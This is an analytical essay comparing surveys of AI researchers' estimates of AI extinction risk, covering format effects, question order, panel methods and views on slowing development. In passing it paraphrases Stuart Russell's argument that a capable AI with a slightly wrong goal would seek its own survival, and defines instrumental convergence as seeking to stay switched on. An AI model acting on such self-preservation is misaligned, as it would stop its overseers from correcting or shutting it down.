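The follow-up changed both the response format and the examples, so nobody knows which mattered. Commenters on the announcement proposed separating them by having one group answer in percentages after seeing the rare events and another answer as 1-in-X after seeing common ones, such as a die landing on five. When writing the FAQ in October 2025, Grace knew of no second study that had found the effect. AI Impacts used percentages in all of its published rounds, so there is no direct evidence of how AI researchers would respond to the 1-in-X format.

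### Grace's replies

Grace gives several reasons to think that researchers who write 5% don't mean something far smaller. One is that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001%, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally write 0% or 1%. This is a good argument against reading 5% as "almost nothing", but it doesn't explain the experiment, because the graduates could also have written 0% or 1% and their median for extinction was still 5%.

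Grace also doubts that respondents who answered 5% meant less than 1%, because many others answered 10% or 50%. It would be odd if those higher answers were all confused attempts to express a tiny number, and just as odd if they were sincere but hardly anyone's real estimate was around 5%.

This argument supports the mean more strongly than the median. On the general extinction question in 2023, 53% of respondents answered below 10%. If all of them had really meant zero, the median would be zero. The mean would still be at least about 11%, because those answers contribute at most 5.3 points to the 16.2%. But this calculation assumes that people who answered 10% or more would give the same answers if the question were asked in another format, and the experiment with the graduates gives some reason to doubt that.

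Researchers who had thought a lot about AI risk gave higher estimates than the others. This may be evidence that comparisons with other improbable events don't lower people's estimates for good, since people who spend years on the subject come across many such events. But worried people have more reason to think about AI risk, so their estimates may be high despite those comparisons.

Grace and colleagues add that AI researchers' expertise and mathematical training may make them less sensitive to the format. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, made a similar point about the experts in the tournament, most of whom already had considered views. A commenter replied that the effect is so large that it could be much weaker among experts and still lower their estimates greatly. If the new format lowered experts' estimates by a factor of 10,000 instead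 of 750,000, a risk of 5% would still become 1 in 200,000.

The argument about considered views applies to only some of the people AI Impacts surveyed. In 2023, about four in ten said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject. Those who had hardly thought about it may be nearly as easy to influence as the graduates.

Grace's replies make it unlikely that researchers' estimates would fall by anything like a factor of a million, but they don't rule out a fall large enough to bring the median well below 5%. AI Impacts could test this in a future round by asking a few hundred people to answer in the 1-in-X format, half of them with examples and half without.

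### Why did only the value question change in 2023?

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean on the value question fell by five points, while the mean on the general extinction question hardly moved. The gap between the two means grew by 5.5 points, with a margin of error of at most about 4.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The percent sign can't explain the change, because any effect it had would have been present in every round.

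The value question had the same wording in both years, but the questions before it were different. In the 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire, respondents first estimated when human-level AI would arrive, then came to questions about an "intelligence explosion", and then to the value question. The extinction questions came much later, after a block on AI safety and just before the questions about respondents themselves.

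AI Impacts changed the order of the questions in 2023. Respondents still reached the value question third, but about half of them had just rated how much concern eleven AI-related scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The extinction questions still came at the end.

People who have just been thinking about an intelligence explosion may give more probability to dramatic outcomes. Moving the intelligence explosion questions away from the value question could therefore have lowered the answers for "extremely bad". But it should have lowered "extremely good" by a similar amount, and that mean fell by only one point. In the 2016 survey, on which AI Impacts closely modelled the 2022 one, the mean for an extremely bad outcome was 9%, so the older order of questions doesn't always produce high answers. The 2023 data can't show whether the order mattered, because nobody that year received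 the 2022 questionnaire. To find out, AI Impacts would have to give the old order to a random group in a later round.

The eleven scenarios that respondents rated for concern are mostly familiar problems. Those most often rated a "substantial" or "extreme" concern were false information such as deepfakes (86%) and the manipulation of public opinion (79%). Authoritarian control of populations (73%) and worsening inequality (71%) also ranked high. Someone who has just rated such problems may imagine a bad future as one with more of them, and move probability from "extremely bad" to "on balance bad".

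The results don't fit this explanation well. The mean for "on balance bad" rose by only one point in 2023, while the means for the neutral and "on balance good" outcomes rose by three points each. Two of the eleven scenarios describe AI systems with the wrong goals, and one of those ends in catastrophe, so the list could have made some people more worried. Only about half of the respondents saw the list. If the other half's mean stayed at 14%, those who saw it would need a mean of about 4% to bring the overall mean down to 9%.

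An analyst could test this directly with the data that AI Impacts released, by comparing answers to the value question from people who rated the scenarios and people who didn't. The software chose at random who saw the scenarios, and each half has about 1,350 people, enough to detect a difference of about two points.

Respondents in 2023 had to answer the value question before they could continue, whereas 179 of the people who started the 2022 survey never answered it. Even if all 179 had answered 0%, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6%, so their missing answers can explain at most about two thirds of the fall in the mean from 2022 to 2023.

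Making the question compulsory could also have produced careless answers from people who would have preferred to skip it. Someone in a hurry might put 100% on "more or less neutral", or 20% on each of the five outcomes. An analyst could count such answers in the public file and see how far the mean changes without them, but the file doesn't record who would have skipped the question.

The requirement that answers add up to 100% can't explain the change, because it also applied in 2022, but it may affect the level of the answers. With five boxes to fill, a person who has no idea might start from 20% in each and adjust from there, which would make the estimate for the worst outcome too high. On the other hand, the requirement makes people consider how much probability to leave for good and neutral futures. The extinction questions have a single box, so a person can write 30% without thinking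 about the other 70%. Both effects are plausible, and measuring them would require asking a random group about extremely bad outcomes alone.

The order of questions could also have kept the extinction answers high. In 2023, 1,322 people read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and 1,329 answered a question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research, so the software apparently divided respondents evenly between the two. Russell argues that a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal may do great harm while pursuing it, and that it will try to ensure its own survival because it can't achieve the goal otherwise. People who had just read this may have given higher answers to the extinction question at the end.

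The public answers can also be used to test this. If people who read Russell's argument gave clearly higher estimates of extinction than those who didn't, part of the gap between 9% and 16.2% would come from what they had just read. With about 1,300 people in each group, a difference of two percentage points would be visible.

Until someone runs these comparisons, a real change of opinion also remains possible. Researchers may have become less worried about the long-run effects of HLMI without becoming less worried about AI as a whole. None of the proposed questionnaire effects explains the full fall on its own, but several small ones together could.

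### Numbers without data

A more fundamental criticism is that the percentages have no basis, however carefully AI Impacts words the questions. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) calls all such estimates "a hunch with a percent sign". A forecast of rain rests on physics and long weather records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on a century of aviation data. AI has never caused an extinction, so there is no record to count from and no agreed method of calculation. Shendruk also argues that averaging many experts' guesses only produces another baseless number.

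Averaging does remove one kind of error. Suppose each respondent's answer differs from the true risk by an error *b* that everyone shares, plus a personal error with a standard deviation of *σ*. The average of *n* answers is then wrong by roughly

*b* ± *σ*/√*n*

The second term is the standard error, which was only about 0.6 percentage points for the general extinction question in 2023. The shared error includes any effect of wording or response format and any mistaken belief common among AI researchers. Shendruk's objection is correct about this error, which doesn't shrink as more people answer.

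In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues say that subject-matter experts often forecast poorly, and that their respondents show signs of inaccuracy across the survey's questions. But they maintain that AI researchers are among the people best placed to make an informed guess, because they know the technology and have watched it develop. Shendruk cites the caveat about forecasting as support for the broader claim that experts guess no better than anyone else.

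In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace answers critics of the survey who made the same objection about a lack of models. Grace agrees that there is little reason to consider the forecasts highly reliable, and would prefer a trustworthy quantitative model if one existed. But the survey measures what researchers believe, which is useful to know even if their beliefs are poorly founded. It shows that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction, contrary to the frequent claim that none are, which would be a good reason for the public to feel reassured if it were true.

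This reply succeeds because it requires only that the answers be sincere. Grace's other reply is more open to dispute. Grace argues that governments can't avoid guessing, since a decision to speed up a technology or regulate it is already a bet on its benefits and harms. Grace adds that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of the official who has to decide. That may be so, but Shendruk disputes that knowledge of machine learning helps anyone predict the fate of humanity, and the survey contains no evidence on that point.

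Treating the answers as a measure of opinion assumes that respondents already had an opinion to report. Those who had hardly thought about the subject probably formed one while reading the question. Their median on the extinction questions was also 5%. That figure could recur in every survey because the same question leads new respondents with no settled view to the same round number.

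## Did the events between the surveys change researchers' views of risk?

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, chatbots reached the general public and governments began to discuss regulating AI. Grace and colleagues mention all of the events below in their paper on the 2023 survey:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 August 2022 | AI Impacts closes the 2022 survey |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
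| February 2023 | Microsoft adds a chatbot to its search engine, Bing |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute publishes a letter asking labs to pause the training of more powerful systems for six months |
| May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position on the EU's AI Act |
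| July 2023 | A US Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on AI regulation |
| September 2023 | California's governor signs an executive order on AI |
| 11 to 24 October 2023 | AI Impacts runs the 2023 survey |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| November 2023 | The UK hosts the AI Safety Summit |

The last two events came too late to influence anyone's answers, although the paper cites them among the developments that preceded the survey.

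Over the same period, the forecast dates for human-level AI moved much earlier, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell by five percentage points, and the mean answers to the extinction questions hardly changed.

### Why two surveys cannot isolate one event

The difference between two surveys is a single number that combines many effects:

change = effect of ChatGPT + effect of GPT-4 + effect of the letters + … + effect of changes to the survey

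A five-point fall could mean that one event lowered estimates by five points, or that GPT-4 raised them by three and something else lowered them by eight. No group of machine learning researchers missed the events of 2023, so the respondents have no comparison group. AI Impacts also changed the payment, the venues and the order of the questions in the same period.

More frequent surveys would have made it easier to tell which events, if any, changed researchers' views. A survey in January 2023, for example, would have come after ChatGPT but before GPT-4 and the letters. When an event happens while a survey is open, analysts can also estimate its effect by comparing the people who answered just before it with those who answered just after. The 2023 survey closed six days before the US executive order, so they can't make that comparison for the order.

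ChatGPT and the events after it cannot have caused any change of opinion that had already happened by 3 August 2022.

### Which opinions moved, and when

In all three surveys, AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now. It defined this research as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI instead of improving its capabilities. Other respondents read Stuart Russell's argument about the alignment problem and then rated how important the problem is, how hard it is, and how valuable it is to work on today.

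| Share of respondents saying that | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research should get more or much more priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |
| Safety research should get much more priority | 14% | 33% | 34% |
| Alignment is a very important problem, or among the most important in the field | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| Alignment is among the most important problems in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
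| Alignment is harder than other problems in AI | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| Alignment is more valuable to work on today than other problems | 8% | 27% | 31% |
| Alignment is less valuable to work on today than other problems | 63% | 40% | 30% |

Support for safety research rose by 21 points, from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023, and 20 of those points came before ChatGPT's release. The 49% comes from AI Impacts' page on the 2022 survey. In their paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues give 48% in the text and percentages that add up to 47% in a table, perhaps because they treated incomplete answers differently. With any of these 2016 figures, support rose by at least 20 points by 2022.

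Much of the increase in support for giving AI safety more priority may have happened by 2019. That autumn, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 68% wanted AI safety to have more priority (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Their definition of AI safety was broader than the one used in 2016 and included making systems "more robust, more trustworthy", which few engineers would oppose, so the wording may explain part of the increase. It can't explain why 69% wanted more priority for AI safety in 2022, because AI Impacts used the 2016 definition again that year.

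Researchers had been arguing about the harms of their work well before ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues describe how, in 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against a military project. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of a text generator, GPT-2, because it might be misused, and in 2020 NeurIPS began requiring a statement of each paper's social impact. Any of these events could have increased support for safety research, but the surveys can't separate their effects either.

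Respondents said how much society should prioritize safety research relative to the present, which makes the steady share who wanted more after 2022 harder to interpret. If society gave this research more attention in 2023 than in 2022, a researcher with a fixed idea of the right amount should have become less likely to want more. The share stayed at about 70%, so either researchers saw little increase in attention or they raised their idea of how much was needed.

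Opinions about alignment also changed mostly before 2022. The share who considered it harder than other problems rose by 24 points between 2016 and 2022, and then didn't change at all. The share who called it at least "very important" rose by 19 points and then slipped by four, which is within the range of chance even if all 738 respondents in 2022 had answered. (The 2016 paper's table drops the word "very" from this option. If respondents saw it that way, the option was easier to choose in 2016 and the real rise was larger.)

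Two answers about alignment did change after 2022. The share of respondents calling it one of the most important problems in the field fell from 21% to 13%. The mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome also fell, after rising earlier. The share who thought alignment less valuable to work on today than other problems fell from 40% to 30%. AI Impacts' page on the 2022 results does not give the number of people who answered these questions, but about 105 would be enough to make both changes statistically significant.

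One would expect the second of these changes from researchers who now forecast human-level AI sooner. Someone who thinks it is 37 years away may see little point in working on its goals now, but may see more point if it is 24 years away. They can change their mind about this without thinking the problem is harder or more dangerous than before.

### Three explanations

One possible reason for the steady risk estimates is that the news moved people in opposite directions. GPT-4 may have alarmed some researchers, while others may have found it reassuring that a chatbot trained on human writing mostly did as people asked. If the two groups were about equal, the average would stay the same but the answers would spread out. In statistical terms, where the variance is the square of the standard deviation,

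variance after = variance before + variance of the shifts + 2 × covariance of shifts and earlier answers

If people's shifts are unrelated to their earlier answers, the covariance is zero and the spread must grow.

On the value question, the mean probabilities of the best and worst outcomes both fell, which is the opposite of what we would expect if news had pushed researchers' views apart. News could instead have drawn people at both ends towards the middle, for instance if using a chatbot made advanced AI seem more ordinary.

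The extinction questions are a weaker test. The standard deviation went from 22.1 to 23.0 points on the general question and from 26.2 to 26.0 on the loss-of-control question. If half of the researchers had raised their general estimate by six points and the other half had lowered theirs by six, the standard deviation would have risen only to 22.9, about as much as it did. This ignores the fact that estimates can't go below 0%. With 149 answers in 2022, even opposite shifts of ten points could have gone unnoticed. Fairly large numbers of researchers may therefore have changed their minds about extinction without clearly affecting the results.

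A second explanation is that many respondents gave the question little thought. If so, their answers should cluster at round numbers and not change in response to events. The answers do cluster, which helps keep the median at 5%. There is also little sign that the events made researchers think much more about the subject. In 2016, 39% said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about when human-level AI would be developed. In 2023, about 40% said the same about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, though the comparison is rough because the topics differ.

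Careless answers could explain the steady median, but if respondents had ignored events entirely, the mean would not have risen by five points by 2022 and then fallen by five. This movement suggests that at least some people were answering differently. An analyst could test for careless answers in AI Impacts' public data by comparing respondents who had thought little about the subject with those who had thought a lot. If carelessness explains the steady median, the first group's answers should be almost the same in every round, and any movement should come from the second group.

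The third explanation is that the events changed researchers' beliefs about how fast AI would advance but not about whether people could control it. ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed what AI could do, which is direct evidence about how soon it might do more, but much weaker evidence about whether people could control a system far more capable than themselves. If researchers drew this distinction, their forecast dates should have changed without a change in their estimates of extinction risk.

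Most of the results fit the view that events changed when researchers expected advanced AI but not how risky they thought it was. Between 2022 and 2023 the forecast dates changed substantially, while the perceived difficulty of alignment, support for safety research and the answers on extinction stayed almost the same. Respondents also placed a higher value on working on alignment today, which fits because that value depends partly on the dates. The main exception is the value question, where the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell. Changes in the questionnaire and the respondents may explain some of that fall, but nobody has shown that they explain all of it.

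The two public letters were about danger rather than speed, so they could have changed views about control, but researchers may have discounted them. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 671 respondents to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research. About 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Anyone who held that view would have had little reason to raise their estimate in response to growing public worry. However, many signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement were AI researchers, and the question didn't ask specifically about their concerns.

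AI Impacts added more direct questions about control in 2023. Of the 912 people asked, only 20% gave better than even odds that users of leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices. On another question, 82% thought it likely that at least some leading systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Neither question has earlier results to compare with, so the answers don't show whether the events of 2023 changed these views, but a later survey could compare its results with these.

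### An audience before and after a debate

The AI Impacts surveys can't show how much researchers' estimates change after they hear an argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured this instead for the audience at a book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to Soares for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

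About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after. The main question was AI Impacts' general extinction question with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded". People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the analysts calculated averages from the midpoints.

The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed where they were. The less people had heard about the subject before, the more they tended to move:

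| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

(The total includes one person who had heard nothing about the subject. "Expert" is how people described themselves.)

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their mean estimate beforehand was three times that of the AI researchers in 2023. The study had no comparison group. The speaker and the moderator wrote the study, and the audience answered the second survey minutes after the event, when some may have felt pressure to agree. Nobody surveyed them again weeks later to see whether the change had lasted.

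Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates more than people who knew it well, perhaps because the arguments were new to them. The two groups gave much the same estimates before the event, so the newcomers were not simply catching up. If AI researchers behave in the same way, a year of news about risks they had already considered would have changed few of their estimates. Researchers who had thought little about the subject would have been more likely to change theirs, but only if they paid attention to the arguments, and much of the news in 2023 was about what chatbots could do.

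The AI Impacts surveys could also have missed an effect as large as the one at Harvard. The rise from 50.5% to 56.9% there multiplied the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by about 1.3. The same increase in the odds would raise the researchers' 2022 mean on the general extinction question from 15.7% to about 19.4%. That 3.7-point rise is within the 95% interval for the actual change, which extends up to 4.3 points.

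Settled views can be much harder to change. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together concerned experts, who put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and sceptics, who put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially towards the other's view.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. If people who had studied the subject expected even the most informative events they could think of to change their views so little, it is less surprising that the events of 2023 left most researchers' estimates of extinction risk roughly unchanged.

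### What a panel would show

A panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so a change in its results can't come from different people answering. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report the first panel of AI forecasts. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 respondents to the 2016 survey and matched 49 of them with their earlier answers. The year by which this group gave human-level AI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076. In the full samples of 2016 and 2019, which contained mostly different people, it moved only from 2058 to 2060.

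The panel had only 49 people, so its 14-year shift could be due to chance. If the shift was real, the researchers from 2016 had become more sceptical, while newcomers who gave earlier dates kept the overall figure steady. The same could have happened with the risk estimates, and surveys of new samples would not have shown it.

A panel can also show how many people moved in each direction. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions AI experts and skilled forecasters every month. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked them how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' mean rose by only 0.2 levels. Among the 264 experts and forecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast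 by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Two separate samples would have shown the small rise in the mean but not these larger individual changes.

That question was about the size of AI's impact, which could be good or bad. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes how the institute asked the same panel about the chance of AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. If the institute repeats this question, it can count how many people raised or lowered their estimates.

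A panel also measures change more precisely, because most of the differences between people cancel out when each person is compared with their own earlier answer. The standard error of the average change is

σ × √(2(1 − ρ) / n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers, n is the number of people, and ρ is the correlation between their first and second answers. With a standard deviation of 23 points and an assumed correlation of 0.7, a panel of 300 people would have a standard error of about 1.0 point. Two separate samples of 300 would have one of about 1.9.

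For each of the three explanations, a panel could look for a pattern that separate samples can't reveal:

| Explanation | What the same people's answers should show |
|---|---|
| News moved people in opposite directions | Many clear rises and many clear falls, continuing in later rounds |
| People gave the question little thought | Unchanged answers, or jumps between round numbers that have nothing to do with events |
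| Events changed beliefs about speed but not control | Earlier dates and steady risk estimates from the same people |

Panels also have problems. Only 24% of the 2016 respondents replied when Zhang and colleagues wrote to them again, and people with undergraduate degrees from Asia were underrepresented among those who did. People who are asked the same question repeatedly may think more about it, or remember and repeat their last answer. A panel that recruits nobody new can't show what the newest researchers believe, so it works best alongside fresh samples.

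AI Impacts combined the two methods when it resurveyed earlier participants in 2022, but its page on that survey gives no results for them. Those results would help explain the rise in the mean between 2016 and 2022. To study the events of 2023, AI Impacts would have had to question the 2022 respondents again.

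## Do other surveys of AI researchers find the same figure?

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues is the closest match to the AI Impacts series. It put the value question to researchers who had published at the same two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and their median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%, compared with AI Impacts' 5%. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) measured researchers' attitudes to AI risk by their worries and the statements they agreed with, rather than by probabilities.

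| | Zhang and colleagues | 2023 ESPAI | O’Donovan and colleagues | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | Autumn 2019, partly March 2020 | October 2023 | June and July 2024 | Published 2025 |
| Population | NeurIPS and ICML authors | Authors at six venues | Authors of AI-related preprints | Mostly NeurIPS authors |
| Invited | 2,652 | 20,066 | 99,516 | 1,090 |
| Respondents | 524 | 2,778 | 4,260 | 111 |
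| Response rate | 20% | 15% | 4% to 8%, depending on the count | 10% |
| Result on catastrophe | Median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome | Median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome | 3% name existential risk as their main worry | 77% say technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |

### A median of 2% in 2019

In 2019, 373 participants answered the value question. Their median probabilities were 20% for an extremely good outcome and 10% for an "on balance bad" one, the same as in 2016. Their mean for an extremely bad outcome was 7%, compared with 9% in 2016, but chance could easily produce a two-point difference between groups of this size.

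The lower median is harder to explain by chance. If the median is 2%, at most half of the group answered 5% or more, whereas 57.8% of respondents did in the 2023 survey. The gap is at least 7.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about five.

However, the two surveys defined human-level machine intelligence differently. Most respondents in 2019 saw a definition that required machines to collectively do "almost all tasks (>90% of all tasks)" that are economically relevant better than the median person paid to do them. The tasks came from O\*NET, a database of what workers in existing occupations do. AI Impacts' definition requires machines to do every task, and to do it more cheaply as well as better. Machines that meet only the 2019 definition could leave up to a tenth of paid tasks to people, so a researcher might reasonably consider them less dangerous.

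Zhang and colleagues had a way to check whether the definition mattered, because they gave the people they recontacted from 2016 the original wording. They turned each person's five probabilities into a single score,

score = 2 × P(extremely good) + P(on balance good) − P(on balance bad) − 2 × P(extremely bad)

and found no significant difference between the two groups. But this check would probably have missed the effect in question. Moving three percentage points from "extremely bad" to "more or less neutral" changes the score by only 0.06. The average score rose by slightly more than that between 2016 and 2019, from 0.52 to 0.59, and even with more than 350 people in each year the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Only 84 people from 2016 replied in 2019.

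No published evidence so far shows whether the definition made much difference. If it made little, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome went from 9% in 2016 to 7% in 2019, 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023, and the whole rise to 2022 came after 2019, by which time support for safety research may already have grown. If the definition did matter, the 2019 figure doesn't belong in the series.

### Worries instead of probabilities

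O'Donovan's team at University College London analysed about 53% more responses than AI Impacts received in 2023. The team invited people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. This group is broader than authors at leading machine learning venues because it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

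The UCL survey's response rate depends on who is counted. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%, the share of invited people who started the survey (7,595). About 5.3% completed it (5,318), and 4.3% remained in the analysis (4,260) after the team removed people who had not clicked "yes" on the consent form. AI Impacts compares this last figure, rounded to 4%, with its own 15%, the share who answered at least one question. It is fairer to compare the shares who finished, which were about 5% for the UCL survey and 14% for the 2023 ESPAI.

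With so many responses, sampling error is at most about 1.5 percentage points, but that doesn't account for any difference between the 5% who finished and the 95% who didn't. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to take part. They didn't pay participants, and AI Impacts notes that they don't appear to have measured non-response bias.

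O’Donovan and colleagues report no probability of extinction, and they object to asking for one. They argue that the ESPAI treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that its questions leave no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Their alternative was an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, sometimes putting one answer into two or three:

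| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that long-term risks receive. But their categories are narrower than AI Impacts' extinction questions, which also cover permanent disempowerment, and one of which is about losing control of AI. The three related categories add up to at most 8.4%, or a little less if some answers fell into more than one, which would be close to the share for misinformation.

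Even so, the 3% doesn't contradict a median of 5%. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance thinks it very unlikely, and may worry more about false information, which is already spreading. If every researcher gave extinction exactly 5%, the share naming it as their main worry could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Another difference is that the UCL respondents didn't have to assume that human-level AI would arrive. About half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term the survey didn't define, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Roughly 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Someone who doubts that such a system will ever exist has little reason to name it as a worry, but can still give a 5% chance of a bad outcome when told to assume that it exists.

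Two other surveys that O'Donovan and colleagues describe also do not test the 5% figure, because their results cannot be converted into a probability of catastrophe. Bao, Calice and Brossard grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw AI's risks and benefits, and the largest group, 41%, saw both as high. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

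### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Severin Field, then a fellow of a Cambridge AI safety programme, tried to find out why experts disagree. One possible reason is that some have never come across the arguments, so Field asked people how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning.

Many respondents knew little about the safety concepts. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew it only by name, and 63% knew as little about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 37% knew at least a little about it. Many respondents were also unfamiliar with specialised machine learning terms. For example, 43% knew little or nothing about empirical risk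 minimization, a standard way to describe how a model learns from data.

The respondents least concerned about catastrophe tended to know least about the safety concepts. Field concludes that better explanations of the basic ideas should come first. But some respondents may have learned the concepts because they were already worried. Prior worry could also explain why ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave higher extinction estimates.

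Field's sample makes the link harder to interpret. Most of the 1,090 people invited were NeurIPS authors, but Field also invited about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn connections and safety researchers from the same Cambridge fellowship. The safety researchers knew the concepts and were very concerned, so including them strengthens any correlation between familiarity and concern. Their nine published average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that they come from only seven people. With 111 respondents, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

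Field asked how strongly people agreed with nine statements. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone rated both statements, at least 20% must have agreed with both. A researcher can consistently hold both views, and might well answer 5% in an AI Impacts survey. Someone who agrees with only one of the statements might also answer 5%, so Field's percentages can't confirm or refute the median.

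### Where the 2024 ESPAI stands

In October 2025 Grace described the results of the 2024 round as "coming soon". A newer AI Impacts article, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, probably covers that round, because no earlier round had 1,580 respondents. The rest of its title, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests the expected dates moved earlier again, but the title gives no date or probability with which to extend the comparison beyond 2023.

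In 2023, 47% of respondents to the general extinction question gave a probability of at least 10%. If that share rose by only three points in 2024, the median would double from 5% to 10%. Chance alone could produce such a rise if about half of the 1,580 respondents in 2024 received the question, as in 2023.

### How fast should AI advance?

Surveys have also asked researchers about the pace of AI development, and opinion seems to have changed a lot. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable systems. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% preferred slower progress.

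| Survey | What researchers judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 ESPAI | The rate of AI progress over five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future | 38% faster, 27% current pace, 35% slower |
| UCL survey, 2024 | "AI should be developed as quickly as possible" | 29% agree, about 40% disagree |
| Survey reported in November 2026 | Slowing or stopping frontier development | More than half in favour |

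The UCL figures come from Tech Brew (2025), which covered the team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

The questions differed between 2023 and 2026 in ways that could produce much of the gap between 35% and over 50%. Sampling error is a smaller problem, because if the questions and the population had been the same, a random sample of about 50 people would have been enough to make a rise that large statistically significant.

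In the ESPAI, AI Impacts asked what pace of AI progress as a whole would make respondents optimistic, and didn't offer stopping as an option. A respondent could want medical AI to advance faster and still want companies to stop training ever more capable general systems. AI Impacts also didn't ask what anyone should do. Someone may think slower progress would be safer but oppose a slowdown because it seems impossible to enforce, or like the current pace but support a pause as a precaution.

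Respondents to the UCL question could disagree that AI should advance "as quickly as possible" and still want it to continue at its present speed, or even somewhat faster. The 40% who disagreed are therefore not directly comparable to the 35% who preferred slower progress in 2023.

Results also depend on who is surveyed. Field asked when people thought AGI should be built, defining it as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided. A survey with many safety researchers would find more support for slowing down than one of conference authors, even if both ran at the same time. The "more than half" figure is also a measure of policy preference, not a risk estimate. Someone might support a pause because they see a 1% chance of extinction, or because they are worried about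 unemployment.

Opinion may still have changed a great deal in three years. The clearest test would be for AI Impacts to repeat its 2023 question to authors at the same venues and ask a random half of them a separate question about stopping frontier development.

A petition can't provide that test. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. The signatories include senior people such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. But they chose to sign, and the list doesn't show how many colleagues read the statement and declined. They also asked for the ability to slow down, not for companies to slow down now.

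### What one researcher's estimate can show

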